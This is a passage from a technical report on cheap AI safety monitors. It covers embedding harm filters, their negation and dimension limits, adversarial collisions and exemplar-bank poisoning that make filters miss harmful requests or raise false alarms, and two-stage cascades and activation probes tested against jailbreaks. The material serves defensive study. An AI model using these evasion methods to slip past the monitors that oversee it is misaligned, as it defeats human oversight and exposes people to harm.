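Quoting a request is also different from making one. A headline about a defendant who searched for "How do I build a pipe bomb?" contains the whole request, so its embedding is likely to be close to the exemplar's. The full article's embedding is less likely to be that close, because the quotation is only a small part of the text.

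Joint models have not always preserved negation and exact wording, though Shah and colleagues write that joint reading can. *NevIR* (2023) tests search models on pairs of documents that are identical except for a key negation. Each pair comes with two questions, one for each document, and a model passes only if it ranks the right document first both times. Random guessing would pass 25% of the pairs. Cross-encoders did best, but only slightly better than guessing, while bi-encoders, keyword-style models and late-interaction models all did worse than guessing.

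A model can score below 25% by ignoring negation, not only by reversing its meaning. Such a model tends to rank the same document first for both questions in a pair, so it gets one right and one wrong and fails the pair. If it did this for every pair, it would score 0% while answering half of the questions correctly.

Late interaction may have done badly because an extra "not" in the document doesn't by itself weaken the best match for any token of the question.

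Including negation in the fine-tuning data significantly improved results in *NevIR*, although the models still did worse than people. This supports the view that much of the loss comes from training. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) criticises the original scoring for testing only whether a model can tell two given documents apart, which is not how search engines are normally evaluated. A bigger limitation for monitoring is that *NevIR* has no threshold and so gives no false-positive rate. Its results date from 2023, and newer models may do better.

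In a filter that stores only harmful examples, losing these distinctions mostly causes false alarms, because warnings and quotations get embeddings close to those of the requests they resemble. Occasionally the loss helps the filter catch a harmful request. Someone who asks which steps to avoid when making a poison may want the same information as someone who asks for the steps, and a filter that ignores the negation flags both.

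### Does the number of dimensions set a limit?

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that embeddings also fail because they have too few dimensions. They describe a search task as a relevance matrix A, with a row for each query and a column for each document. The entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if document j is relevant to query i, and 0 otherwise. The model turns query i into a vector uᵢ and document j into a vector vⱼ, each with d numbers, and scores the pair by the dot product uᵢ · vⱼ. The search succeeds if, for every query, every relevant document scores higher than every irrelevant one.

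In a small example, each of three queries should return a different pair from the same three documents. If the embeddings have one dimension (d = 1), the documents are points on a line. A query can return the two highest or the two lowest, but never the highest and lowest without the middle one. With d = 2, the documents can point in three directions 120 degrees apart. A query that points directly away from one document scores −1 with it and 0.5 with each of the others, so queries can return all three pairs.

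For larger tasks, the answer depends on the matrix's sign-rank. To find it, replace every 0 in A with −1, then look for the matrix of real numbers that has the same pattern of plus and minus signs and the lowest possible rank. (The rank of a matrix is the smallest d for which dot products of d-dimensional vectors can produce all its entries.) Weller and colleagues prove that:

sign-rank − 1 ≤ smallest d that works ≤ sign-rank

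Matrices can have arbitrarily high sign-rank, so for every d there is a search task that no embedding model with d dimensions can get completely right.

Weller and colleagues also tested the limit by experiment. They adjusted the vectors directly, without using any text, until every possible pair of documents ranked as the top two results for some query. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 512 dimensions are enough to do this for up to about 500,000 documents, and 4,096 dimensions for up to about 250 million.

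They then built a dataset, LIMIT, that poses the problem in plain English. It has 50,000 short profiles of what people like and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X", each with two correct profiles. The correct answers all come from the same 46 profiles, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, gives the share of correct profiles that each model placed in its top 100:

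| Model | How it represents a text | Correct profiles in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embeddings | one vector | about 10% |
| GritLM | one vector | 16% |
| Promptriever | one vector | 19% |
| ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 65% |
| BM25 | keywords | nearly 90% |

BM25 did well because the queries repeat words from the profiles. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms in a smaller version of the test, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and the Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 39%.

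The one joint scorer tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, on the smaller version without synonyms, which has only the 46 profiles. It received all the profiles and queries in one prompt and answered all 1,000 queries correctly. On the same version, the best embedding model found less than 60% of the correct profiles when it could return two per query. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far larger than the cross-encoders in low-cost monitors, so this result doesn't show that they would do as well.

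### Replies to the dimension argument

The number of dimensions doesn't explain these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 profiles if the vectors can take any values, but real models with 64 or more dimensions still failed.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, cite a 1985 result that if each query has at most k relevant documents, the sign-rank is at most 2k + 1, however many documents there are. For LIMIT, k is 2, so five dimensions are enough in theory. Weller and colleagues' higher experimental estimates seem to come from their training objective. With a different objective, Bangachev and colleagues needed close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents.

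A solution in five dimensions may be useless in practice, because relevant and irrelevant documents can have almost the same score. For a million documents, the known construction guarantees a margin (the distance between the threshold and the nearest score) of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which is far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. A useful system needs a larger margin so that small changes to a text don't change the result.

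Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, also find that the dimension needed grows with k and not with the number of documents, n. They give the largest possible gap between relevant and irrelevant scores, for vectors of length 1, as:

n / √(k(n − 1)(n − k))

For three documents and k = 2, the largest possible gap is 1.5, which the arrangement at 120 degrees achieves. As n grows, this maximum shrinks towards 1/√k, or about 0.71 for pairs, so even a very large collection allows a wide gap in principle. Bangachev and colleagues show that getting close to the maximum requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), which grows slowly with n.

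A later version of Weller and colleagues' paper has its own bound for a margin m, which Bangachev and colleagues quote:

d ≥ log(number of possible sets of k documents) / log(1 + 1/m)

For all pairs of a million documents and a margin of 0.35, the lower bound is only about 20 dimensions. The true requirement may be higher, but the bound doesn't show that the 384 or more dimensions in real encoders are too few.

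The harder part is training an encoder that gives each new query a suitable vector. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested this on 20 search datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents. Real encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%, even after fine-tuning.

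Wikum and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder answered every LIMIT training query perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new queries, although all of those documents had appeared in training. The encoder had memorised the training queries instead of learning a rule that works for new ones. A fine-tuned late-interaction model found 99.8%, though Wikum and colleagues note that their fine-tuning setup may explain part of the gap. They also prove that a small network could perfectly solve one artificial task, which real traffic may not resemble, but that a broad class of training methods would need an impractical number of steps to find that network.

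### What this means for a harm label

A monitor needs far fewer dimensions than LIMIT does. LIMIT requires retrieving almost every possible pair of documents, whereas a monitor with one harm label only has to divide texts into two groups. Its relevance matrix has a single row and a sign-rank of 1. With 20 policy categories that can occur in any combination, the matrix has 20 rows, so 20 dimensions are enough. The sign-rank bound therefore gives no reason to expect a harm filter with 384 dimensions to fail.

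It also doesn't show that the filter will work. Suitable vectors may exist for every text, but the encoder still has to compute them for texts it has never seen. LIMIT is relevant to monitoring mainly because of this requirement, and because each profile lists many likes while each query is about only one. A long message with one harmful sentence has the same structure.

The limit on dimensions could matter more when a company searches its logs, because an investigator may want to retrieve any combination of texts, using rules written after the encoder was trained. Even then, the matrix has only one row per rule, and Weller and colleagues have no theoretical result for searches where some mistakes are acceptable.

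The number of dimensions also affects how often unrelated texts match by chance. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), a paper on gaps in embedding search, low-dimensional embeddings produce more false matches as the collection grows, and their quality falls faster than that of keyword-style vectors. A bank of 1,000 exemplars is tiny compared with a search collection, so this finding supports testing each new exemplar more than it supports using a larger embedding model.

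### Texts that attackers build to collide

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) define a semantic collision as a text that a language-processing model judges to be similar to an unrelated text. They produced collisions for models that performed four tasks. The models for recognising paraphrases and ranking documents used joint scoring. The models for suggesting chat replies, a plain bi-encoder and a poly-encoder, used embeddings. The summarisation model combined the two approaches by making a vector for each sentence and then processing all the vectors together.

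Collisions were easy to produce for both kinds of model. The table gives the success rate for collisions that could be gibberish, then for collisions that had to read like natural text.

| Task and measure of success | Scoring method | Any text | Natural-looking text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, first dataset: judged a paraphrase | joint | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Paraphrases, Quora questions: judged a paraphrase | joint | 97.3% | 88.8% |
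| Document ranking: irrelevant article enters the top 10 | joint | 49.9% | 12.3% |
| Chat replies: ranked first | bi-encoder | 99.8% | 86.0% |
| Chat replies: ranked first | poly-encoder | 99.4% | 86.6% |
| Summaries: ranked first | mixed | 99.4% | 30.4% |

These figures don't show which method is safer, because the tasks and measures of success differ. Among the joint models, collisions succeeded least often against document ranking, but there they had to raise irrelevant articles that started between rank 900 and rank 1,000, and the final ranking included a keyword score that they could not raise. Song and colleagues also had full access to each model's internals, which an outside attacker would have only if the company used a public model or its own model leaked.

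The models in that study are now old, but *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2026) reports such collisions in current encoders too.

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) compared nine embedding models under an attack they call GASLITE. The attacker adds texts with a chosen message to a collection of 8.8 million passages and tries to get them into the top 10 search results. When the attacker knew the exact query, an added text came first every time on all nine models.

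The similarity scores in that test matter more for a filter than the rankings do. On MiniLM, a small and popular encoder, the attacker's message alone had an average cosine of 0.016 with the target query. The finished text, which still contained the message, averaged 0.974. On another encoder, E5, the average rose from 0.685 to 0.971. With either encoder, a filter at WSO2's default threshold of 0.65 would treat a finished text with the average score as a match.

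The encoders differed more when the attacker knew only the subject of the queries. On six of the nine models, ten added texts reached the top 10 for more than half of the unseen queries, averaged over eight subjects. On the Contriever models, a single added text reached the top 10 for every query. When the queries could be about anything, 100 added texts reached the top 10 for only 5% to 20% of queries on most models.

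Ben-Tov and Sharif connect these differences partly to how the encoders compare vectors. Models that use the dot product were more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity, because a very long vector can have a high dot product with many queries. A filter that scales every vector to length 1 removes that advantage.

The other property is how evenly texts spread through the embedding space. If they spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random texts would typically be within about 0.04 of zero. On E5, random pairs score much higher because their vectors are crowded into one part of the space, and E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM. The link between spread and resistance to attack is a correlation across a small number of models, so an even spread may not be what protects an encoder. The owner of a filter can measure the spread by embedding a few thousand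 unrelated texts and averaging their similarities.

Choosing a more resistant encoder also helps a filter less than it helps a search engine. The encoders differed in resistance when one text had to match many different queries, but an attacker who wants to trigger a filter has to match only one exemplar. All nine encoders were vulnerable to this single-exemplar attack, as were three newer ones that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested later.

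### What a collision does to a filter

A harmless text causes a false alarm if its embedding nearly matches that of a harmful exemplar, and even a small share of such texts can greatly reduce a filter's precision. When 0.1% of texts are harmful, a filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has a precision of about 47%. If that filter screens 10 million texts and someone adds 10,000 of these harmless texts, only 0.1% of traffic, precision falls to 31%. Reviewing the added texts at one minute each would take 167 hours.

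If the owner removes the exemplar or raises the threshold to stop the flood of false alarms, the filter starts to miss the real attacks that the exemplar used to catch.

A collision can also make a filter miss a harmful text. A filter that takes a vote among harmful and harmless exemplars will pass a harmful text that lands next to harmless entries. A threshold filter with only harmful exemplars can also miss the text if it collides with any ordinary text that the filter would pass. Suppose the two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.97, which corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees. If the ordinary text is 74 degrees from the nearest harmful exemplar, the harmful text is at least 60 degrees from every harmful exemplar, so its similarity to each is at most 0.5, well below a threshold of 0.7.

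A harmful text that the filter misses matters only if it still conveys the request to the model behind the filter. This seems possible, because GASLITE's texts kept their message readable while matching an unrelated target, but Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked search engines, not safety filters.

### Contamination of the bank

If a bank takes in new entries from live traffic, an attacker can influence future verdicts by sending texts that the owner will store. Some owners, for example, add every confirmed attack as a harmful exemplar and every confirmed false alarm as a harmless one.

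In the earlier two-dimensional example, the filter flagged text A because two of its three nearest entries were harmful. Suppose an attacker gets two harmless texts with nearly the same embedding as A into the bank. Their similarities to A are close to 1.00, while the closest harmful exemplar's is 0.94. Two of A's three nearest entries are now harmless, so the filter passes A and anything else close to it.

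If an attacker plants an example whose embedding is close to those of ordinary traffic in a threshold filter's set of harmful texts, the filter flags many innocent users until the owner finds and removes the example.

GASLITE suggests how few entries this might take. Ten texts are about 0.0001% of a collection of 8.8 million, but 1% of a bank of 1,000. Ben-Tov and Sharif also took ten texts from their main experiment and used them against OpenWebUI, a chat application that searches a user's documents. They hadn't designed the texts for that collection, and the application split documents into pieces before embedding them. At least one of the ten still appeared in the top three results for 65% of questions on the subject.

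### Fluency checks

Many collisions read like gibberish, so one defence is to reject texts that don't look like natural language. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability.

Perplexity filtering works well against attacks that aren't designed to evade it, but much less well against those that are. When Song and colleagues set the perplexity limit to remove 90% of their unrestricted collisions, it also removed 0% to 5.2% of real texts, depending on the dataset. To remove 90% of their natural-looking collisions, the filter had to remove 13.7% to 94.9% of real texts too. Even 13.7% would mean more than a million false alarms in 10 million real texts. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, a perplexity filter stopped the basic attack, but versions adapted to the filter kept most of their success.

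The check is even harder to use on real traffic, because source code, error logs, mixed languages and typing mistakes can all have high perplexity, and an agent's traffic is full of code and logs. The check also takes nearly as much computation as a joint monitor. Ben-Tov and Sharif used GPT-2, a language model whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters, while the joint version of GLiNER Guard has 147 million. The company could use that computation to run a model that judges harm directly.

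### Several encoders

Collisions built for one encoder may not work on another. Song and colleagues tried collisions built for a BERT paraphrase model on one built from RoBERTa, and none worked. When the second model was another copy of BERT with different random settings, between 39% and 65% still worked. The figures were similar or higher between their bi-encoder and poly-encoder, which came from the same base model.

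A company that fine-tunes a public encoder and keeps the new weights secret therefore gets only partial protection. Using encoders with different base models should help more. But the RoBERTa result comes from one dataset and two joint models, and an attacker with access to both encoders can look for texts with different meanings that get nearly the same embedding from each.

The company must also decide how to combine the verdicts. If it flags a text only when two encoders agree, a collision on one encoder no longer causes a false alarm, but a collision that hides a harmful text from either encoder is enough to cause a miss. If it flags a text when either encoder does, the reverse is true. For example, two filters that each have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and whose errors are independent, would have these rates:

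| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 90% | 1% |
| Flag if both agree | 81% | 0.01% |
| Flag if either does | 99% | 1.99% |

Real encoders make many of the same mistakes, so the actual changes would be smaller. For example, encoders with similar training probably miss negation in similar ways. A second encoder therefore protects better against deliberate collisions than against accidental ones.

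### Control over bank entries

The simplest protection against contamination is to keep live traffic out of the bank until someone has approved it. The owner can also record each entry's source and limit how many entries can come from one account.

A reviewer who reads a planted harmless text will correctly label it harmless. The problem is that its embedding lies among those of harmful entries, which the reviewer can't see by reading the text. Before adding an entry, the owner should therefore look up its nearest neighbours and check whether they have the same label and a similar meaning.

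This check can't be automatic, because the most useful harmless exemplars, such as a question about a bomb calorimeter, also have harmful neighbours. A person or a joint model has to decide whether the text resembles its neighbours in meaning or only has a similar vector.

The owner can also count how often each entry is the nearest match for ordinary traffic. An attack like GASLITE makes one vector similar to many others, so an entry planted this way should match far more texts than most exemplars do. The count would not reveal an entry that targets a single kind of request.

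### A second scorer of another kind

A joint model processes the text itself, so two texts with the same embedding can still get different scores. Of these defences, only the joint model can recover a detail the encoders have lost, such as whether a message makes a request or quotes one. The *NevIR* results are a reason to test the joint model on negation and quotation before relying on it.

It also makes deliberate collisions harder, because the attacker has to fool two models that work differently. How much harder is unknown, since Song and colleagues attacked joint models and embedding models only separately. If the joint model checks only the texts that the embedding filter has flagged, it can remove false alarms, but it will miss a harmful text that the filter didn't flag because it collides with a harmless one.

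## Does a two-stage monitor keep the detections of its expensive stage?

A two-stage monitor, or cascade, can keep nearly all the detections of its expensive stage, but only if the first stage lets very few harmful texts pass. Published cascades come close to this on attacks that resemble their training data. In one test on attacks from unfamiliar sources, the first stage passed more than half of them with high confidence, so the expensive stage never received them. Some cascades need less than a tenth of the expensive stage's compute, while others take about as long as running the expensive stage on every text.

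### Which texts go to the expensive stage

The escalation rate is the share of texts that the first stage passes to the expensive second stage. Two-stage monitors differ in how they choose these texts.

Under an escalate-if-flagged rule, the first stage has one threshold. Texts that score below it pass as harmless, and texts that score above it go to the second, more compute-intensive stage, which makes the final decision. The monitor therefore flags a text only if both stages flag it.

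An escalate-if-unsure rule has two thresholds. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use this version. With a cheap-stage score s and thresholds t₁ < t₂, the rule is:

- s ≤ t₁: pass
- t₁ < s < t₂: escalate
- s ≥ t₂: flag at once

Under both rules, a harmful text that scores too low at the cheap stage is lost, however good the expensive stage is.

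The cost formula is the same for both. Every text costs c₁, and the escalated share q costs a further c₂:

cost per text = c₁ + q · c₂

The cascade costs less than running the expensive stage on all traffic only if q is below 1 − c₁/c₂. If the cheap stage costs half as much as the expensive one, the saving disappears once half the traffic is escalated.

For escalate-if-flagged, recall is a product:

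recall = r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the first stage's recall, and r₂ is the expensive second stage's recall on the harmful texts it receives, which may differ from its recall on all harmful texts.

Suppose a company screens 10 million texts, of which 1,000 are harmful. The cheap stage catches 95% of harmful texts, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and costs 1 unit per text. The expensive stage catches 90% of harmful texts, wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and costs 50 units per text. On its own, the expensive stage catches 900 harmful texts and raises about 10,000 false alarms.

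The cheap stage escalates 950 harmful texts and about 500,000 harmless ones, so q is 5% and the cost per text is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5, which is 7% of the original 50. If the two stages make their errors independently, the expensive stage catches 90% of the 950 harmful texts, or 855, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or 500. The company loses 45 detections, and the precision of its flags rises from 8% to 63%.

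Suppose instead that the monitor uses escalate-if-unsure, and that its first stage flags 60% of harmful texts at once, escalates 35% and passes 5%. It also flags 0.05% of harmless texts at once. The cascade then catches 600 + 0.9 × 350 = 915 of the 1,000 harmful texts, more than the expensive stage alone, because texts flagged at once skip that stage, which would have cleared some of the harmful ones. But the texts flagged at once also include about 5,000 false alarms, ten times the total under escalate-if-flagged.

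### Correlated errors

Real monitors do not make independent errors, because some harmful texts are hard for any model. In the example, the cheap stage misses 50 harmful texts and the expensive stage would miss 100. If the expensive stage would also miss all 50, the cascade catches 900, as many as the expensive stage would catch alone. If the expensive stage would have caught all 50, the cascade catches 850. An escalate-if-flagged cascade therefore catches more harmful texts when both stages miss the same ones.

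On harmless texts, shared errors lead to more false alarms. Depending on how many of the texts that the expensive stage would wrongly flag are escalated by the cheap stage, the cascade raises between zero and 10,000 false alarms. Two models that both react to alarming words would produce a number near 10,000.

The owner can measure the loss by running both stages on the same labelled texts and counting the harmful ones that only the expensive stage catches. Separate recall figures for the two stages give only a range for the loss, which spans 50 detections in this example and widens as the first stage's recall falls.

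### Why the first threshold should favour recall

A false positive at the first stage causes one extra run of the second-stage model, but a harmful text that the first stage misses is never checked again. The owner should therefore set the first stage's threshold much lower than for a monitor that blocks texts by itself. The table below varies this threshold, keeps the same second stage, and still assumes independent errors.

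| Cheap stage: recall | Cheap stage: false-positive rate | Harmful texts caught | False alarms | Cost relative to expensive stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 720 | 100 | 3% |
| 95% | 5% | 855 | 500 | 7% |
| 99% | 15% | 891 | 1,500 | 17% |
| No cheap stage | | 900 | 10,000 | 100% |

The last cascade in the table detects 171 more harmful texts than the monitor in the first row, and it still costs about a sixth as much as the expensive stage alone.

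The owner can also give up some of the reduction in false alarms by lowering the expensive stage's threshold to catch more harmful texts. Suppose the lower threshold gives that stage 96% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Alone, it would raise 100,000 false alarms. Behind a first stage with 95% recall, it catches 912 harmful texts with 5,000 false alarms. That is more detections and fewer false alarms than the expensive stage produces alone at its original threshold. A fair comparison should therefore adjust both thresholds and hold the whole monitor's false-positive rate fixed.

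### A cascade under attack by people

The most demanding test of an escalate-if-flagged cascade comes from Anthropic, which guards its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) started with a single guard model that reads each reply together with its prompt. They then built a two-stage cascade from newer models, in which the first stage is about a third of the size of the second and uses about a third of the compute. They set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier testing, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

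The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original guard, but much of that saving came from updating the expensive model, which alone cut compute threefold. Adding the first stage accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The formula gives a similar figure. With c₂ = 1, c₁ = 1/3 and q = 0.1, the compute is 0.43, a 2.3-fold saving. The first stage uses 77% of that compute, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Escalating less would therefore save little more, and even with no escalation, this first stage would limit the saving to threefold.

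To test whether the cascade lost detections, paid testers looked for jailbreaks that work across many questions. A jailbreak counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The testers found two such vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against the single guard and five in 569,000 against the cascade, or about nine per million attempts in both cases.

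This is encouraging, but such small counts can't rule out a severalfold difference in either direction. The cascade also had a newer expensive stage, which could have made up for detections lost at the first stage. The second round of testing used different questions and rewards, and vulnerabilities in the cascade took less time to find on average. Answering the question directly would require testing the new expensive stage alone under the same attacks.

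### Activation probes as a cheaper first stage

Since the cheap stage dominated the cost of Anthropic's cascade, the next saving had to come from a cheaper one. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal vectors, or activations, of the model it protects. That model computes these vectors anyway while it processes a prompt or writes a reply, so the monitor needs no separate encoder. A linear probe multiplies the activation x at one token by learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1:

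score = σ(w · x + b)

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many. Even an embedding model with 33 million parameters needs roughly 66 million, about 175 times as many as the probe.

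The probe reads all layers and scores every token. Training averages these scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't get a whole conversation flagged. It also gives most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, because each label covers a whole conversation, including an opening that may be harmless. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack testing, the probe beat the small guard used as the first stage and nearly matched the expensive stage.

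In the final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The company ran this version on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, and it used about one-eighth of the earlier cascade's compute. The formula predicts this reduction almost exactly. If the probe's own compute is counted as zero, the total falls from 0.43 to 0.055 of the expensive stage's compute. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. That is the lowest rate of any version, but it is very uncertain because it rests on a single case.

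The final version also judges escalated texts by adding the two stages' raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the guard, rather than using the guard's score alone. The probe's errors are less correlated with the guard's than another guard's errors are, so when one monitor scores an escalated attack too low, the other can raise the total. In tests on stored attacks, such a combination caught more than the small guard alone. The guard never scores an attack that the probe doesn't escalate, however, so the first threshold still has to favour recall.

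Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested probes on prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They used the escalate-if-unsure rule, with Gemini models as the expensive stage. Escalating about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a cascade that beats Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Escalating 8% would cost at least a twelfth if all prompts cost the same, so the cheaper figure must come from a lower escalation rate, or from escalated prompts that are shorter than average. (Some test prompts have over 900,000 tokens.)

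The error in these results is a weighted average in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. A cascade can therefore lower the error by producing fewer false positives, even if it catches fewer attacks. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the best escalation rates were chosen using the test data, which makes them look slightly better than they are. The results support the claim that the cascade is about as good as the large model by this measure, but they don't show that it keeps every detection.

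The probe's design matters a lot when prompts are long. The table shows the share of attacks each monitor missed and the share of ordinary long prompts it flagged.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 99% | 63% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 36% | 43% | 0.0% |
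| Selected probe | 3% | 26% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 14% | 21% | 0.7% |

The two simpler probes fail on long prompts because harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones, as they do in pooled embeddings. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Kramár and colleagues trained all three probes on short prompts only, so the improvement comes from the design.

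The selected probe still missed about twice as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as Flash. A cascade that escalates only uncertain cases can catch those attacks only if the probe scored them in the uncertain range. The published figures don't show how many of the missed attacks the probe confidently scored as safe.

Probes also improve as the protected model grows. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with up to a million labelled examples per task. They measured error as 1 minus the area under the ROC curve. With plenty of labels, this error follows a power law in the model's size N, in billions of parameters:

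E(N) = A · N^(−α)

For one family of models on a task of telling true statements from false ones, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Each doubling in model size cuts the error by about 14%, and the measured error falls from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest. The largest model's probe gets halfway from chance to its best result with about 240 labels, compared with 8,200 for the smallest model's probe.

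The same kind of law holds for the other five tasks, which include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, though the constants differ. In 72% of cases, laws fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the next model's error to within 0.02. A company could use this to estimate how well a probe on its next model will perform before collecting labels. Wu and Wei didn't test cascades, and the area under the curve doesn't measure how many attacks a probe catches when it escalates only 5% of traffic.

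Probes are a strong alternative to embeddings as a first stage because they take almost no compute to run, can score every token and use the activations of the protected model, which is far larger than any low-compute encoder. Embeddings beat activations on long prompts in Ronchetti's tests of kNNGuard, but that method compared untrained activation vectors with a small bank. The tests didn't include trained probes like Anthropic's and Google's.

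Embedding filters have some advantages over probes. A probe reads the model's activations, which a company usually can't access if it uses the model through someone else's service. A probe also can't stop a prompt before the model starts processing it, and each new model needs a new probe. An embedding filter works in front of any model, and its owner can add an example without retraining or use that example to search old traffic. None of these three papers uses an embedding filter as the first stage, so they don't show whether it would escalate more of the harmful texts than a probe would.

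### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar attacks

Escalate-if-unsure relies on the earlier stage being unsure when it is wrong. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found that this assumption can fail badly. Their monitor, GuardChain, has three stages: a list of text patterns, a decision-tree classifier that runs on a CPU, and Mamba-130M, a small language model that runs on a GPU. The classifier scores a prompt mainly by how often words and short strings of characters occur, and escalates it if the score is between 0.35 and 0.65.

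Majhi and colleagues trained the classifier on jailbreaks from four collections and tested it on five others, a source shift. The test had 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts:

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns and classifier | 889 (28%) | 3 of 100 |
| Full cascade, 20% escalated | 1,286 (40%) | 7 of 100 |
| Mamba-130M alone | about 3,116 (97.5%) | about 42 of 100 |

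The first two stages missed 2,307 attacks, or 72%. The paper describes all of these as confident mistakes that never reached the GPU, but by its own figures, escalation recovered 397 of them, leaving 1,910 missed. The cascade escalated only about 669 prompts, including those 397, so at most about 272 of the final misses can have reached the last stage. Between 51% and 60% of all attacks therefore passed undetected without escalation.

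The comparison with Mamba-130M overstates the cascade's loss of detections, because that model also flagged about 42% of the harmless prompts. At the cascade's false-positive rate, it would have caught fewer attacks, but 100 harmless prompts are too few to estimate how many fewer.

Majhi and colleagues attribute the failure to missing vocabulary. A word absent from the training data has no weight in the classifier, so an attack made of unfamiliar words provides little evidence of harm. A second cause may be that many of the training attacks are elaborate role-play prompts, while collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of direct requests. A classifier that had learned to recognise role-play would classify a direct harmful request as harmless.

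An embedding first stage should be less affected by missing vocabulary, because a good encoder gives "explosive" and "detonator" related vectors even if only one of them occurred in the labelled examples. It can still make confident mistakes. A linear embedding classifier computes its score from the new vector alone, whether or not any training text was nearby. A threshold filter passes a text that is far from every harmful exemplar, and a nearest-neighbour vote on such a text can still be unanimous. Galinkin and Sablotny's embedding classifiers also missed many jailbreaks from an outside dataset, but their results don't show how many of those scored near enough to the threshold that escalation could have caught them.

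GuardChain also lost accuracy on familiar attacks. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, the decision trees alone had an F1 of 0.968 and Mamba-130M had 0.960, but the cascade had 0.911. Adding the pattern list to the decision trees was enough to lower F1 to 0.909. The list takes almost no compute, but it made the final decision on about 18% of the prompts, so its mistakes are the most likely cause. The cascade also used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, while the best cut-off for the trees was 0.33.

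### Cascades that save little time

The cost formula includes both stages for escalated texts, but some published savings omit the cost of the first stage for those texts. For the source-shift test, Majhi and colleagues estimate $3.58 per million prompts for the cascade and $6.80 for the GPU stage alone. Their cascade estimate includes the cost of only one stage for each prompt. Charging every prompt for the decision trees, at $2.77 per million, and adding 20.3% of $6.80 for the escalated prompts gives $4.15, which reduces the saving from 1.9-fold to 1.6-fold. The cascade was also slower, at 43 milliseconds per prompt compared with 24 for the GPU stage alone, because the decision trees take longer on a CPU than Mamba-130M does on a GPU.

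Chen found the same in a live test of COGNIT-Guard, which runs a first stage on an ordinary processor and the 322-million-parameter cross-encoder on an accelerator chip. The first stage searches for training texts with similar word frequencies and then runs decision trees, which together take 38.91 milliseconds. It escalated 7 of 130 texts to the cross-encoder. The cascade averaged 41.63 milliseconds, while the cross-encoder's computation alone takes 21.77 milliseconds.

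That comparison somewhat understates the cascade's speed, because each escalated text also took 28.80 milliseconds to travel between the two programs. If every text had gone to the cross-encoder by the same route, the average would have been about 51 milliseconds, and the cascade was about 18% faster than that. If the cross-encoder ran in the same program as the rest of the monitor, most of the travel delay would disappear, and the cascade would be slower than sending every text to the cross-encoder. The 7 escalated texts took about 89 milliseconds each because they waited for both stages.

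Chen also varied the escalation threshold on 635 stored texts, with the word-frequency features computed in advance. The counts below are calculated from the reported accuracy and false-positive rates. The times include both stages for escalated texts, unlike Chen's own averages for this test.

| Escalated | Violations caught, of 397 | Harmless texts flagged, of 238 | Average model time |
|---|---|---|---|
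| 0% | 385 | 6 | 10.5 ms |
| 8% | 386 | 6 | 12.3 ms |
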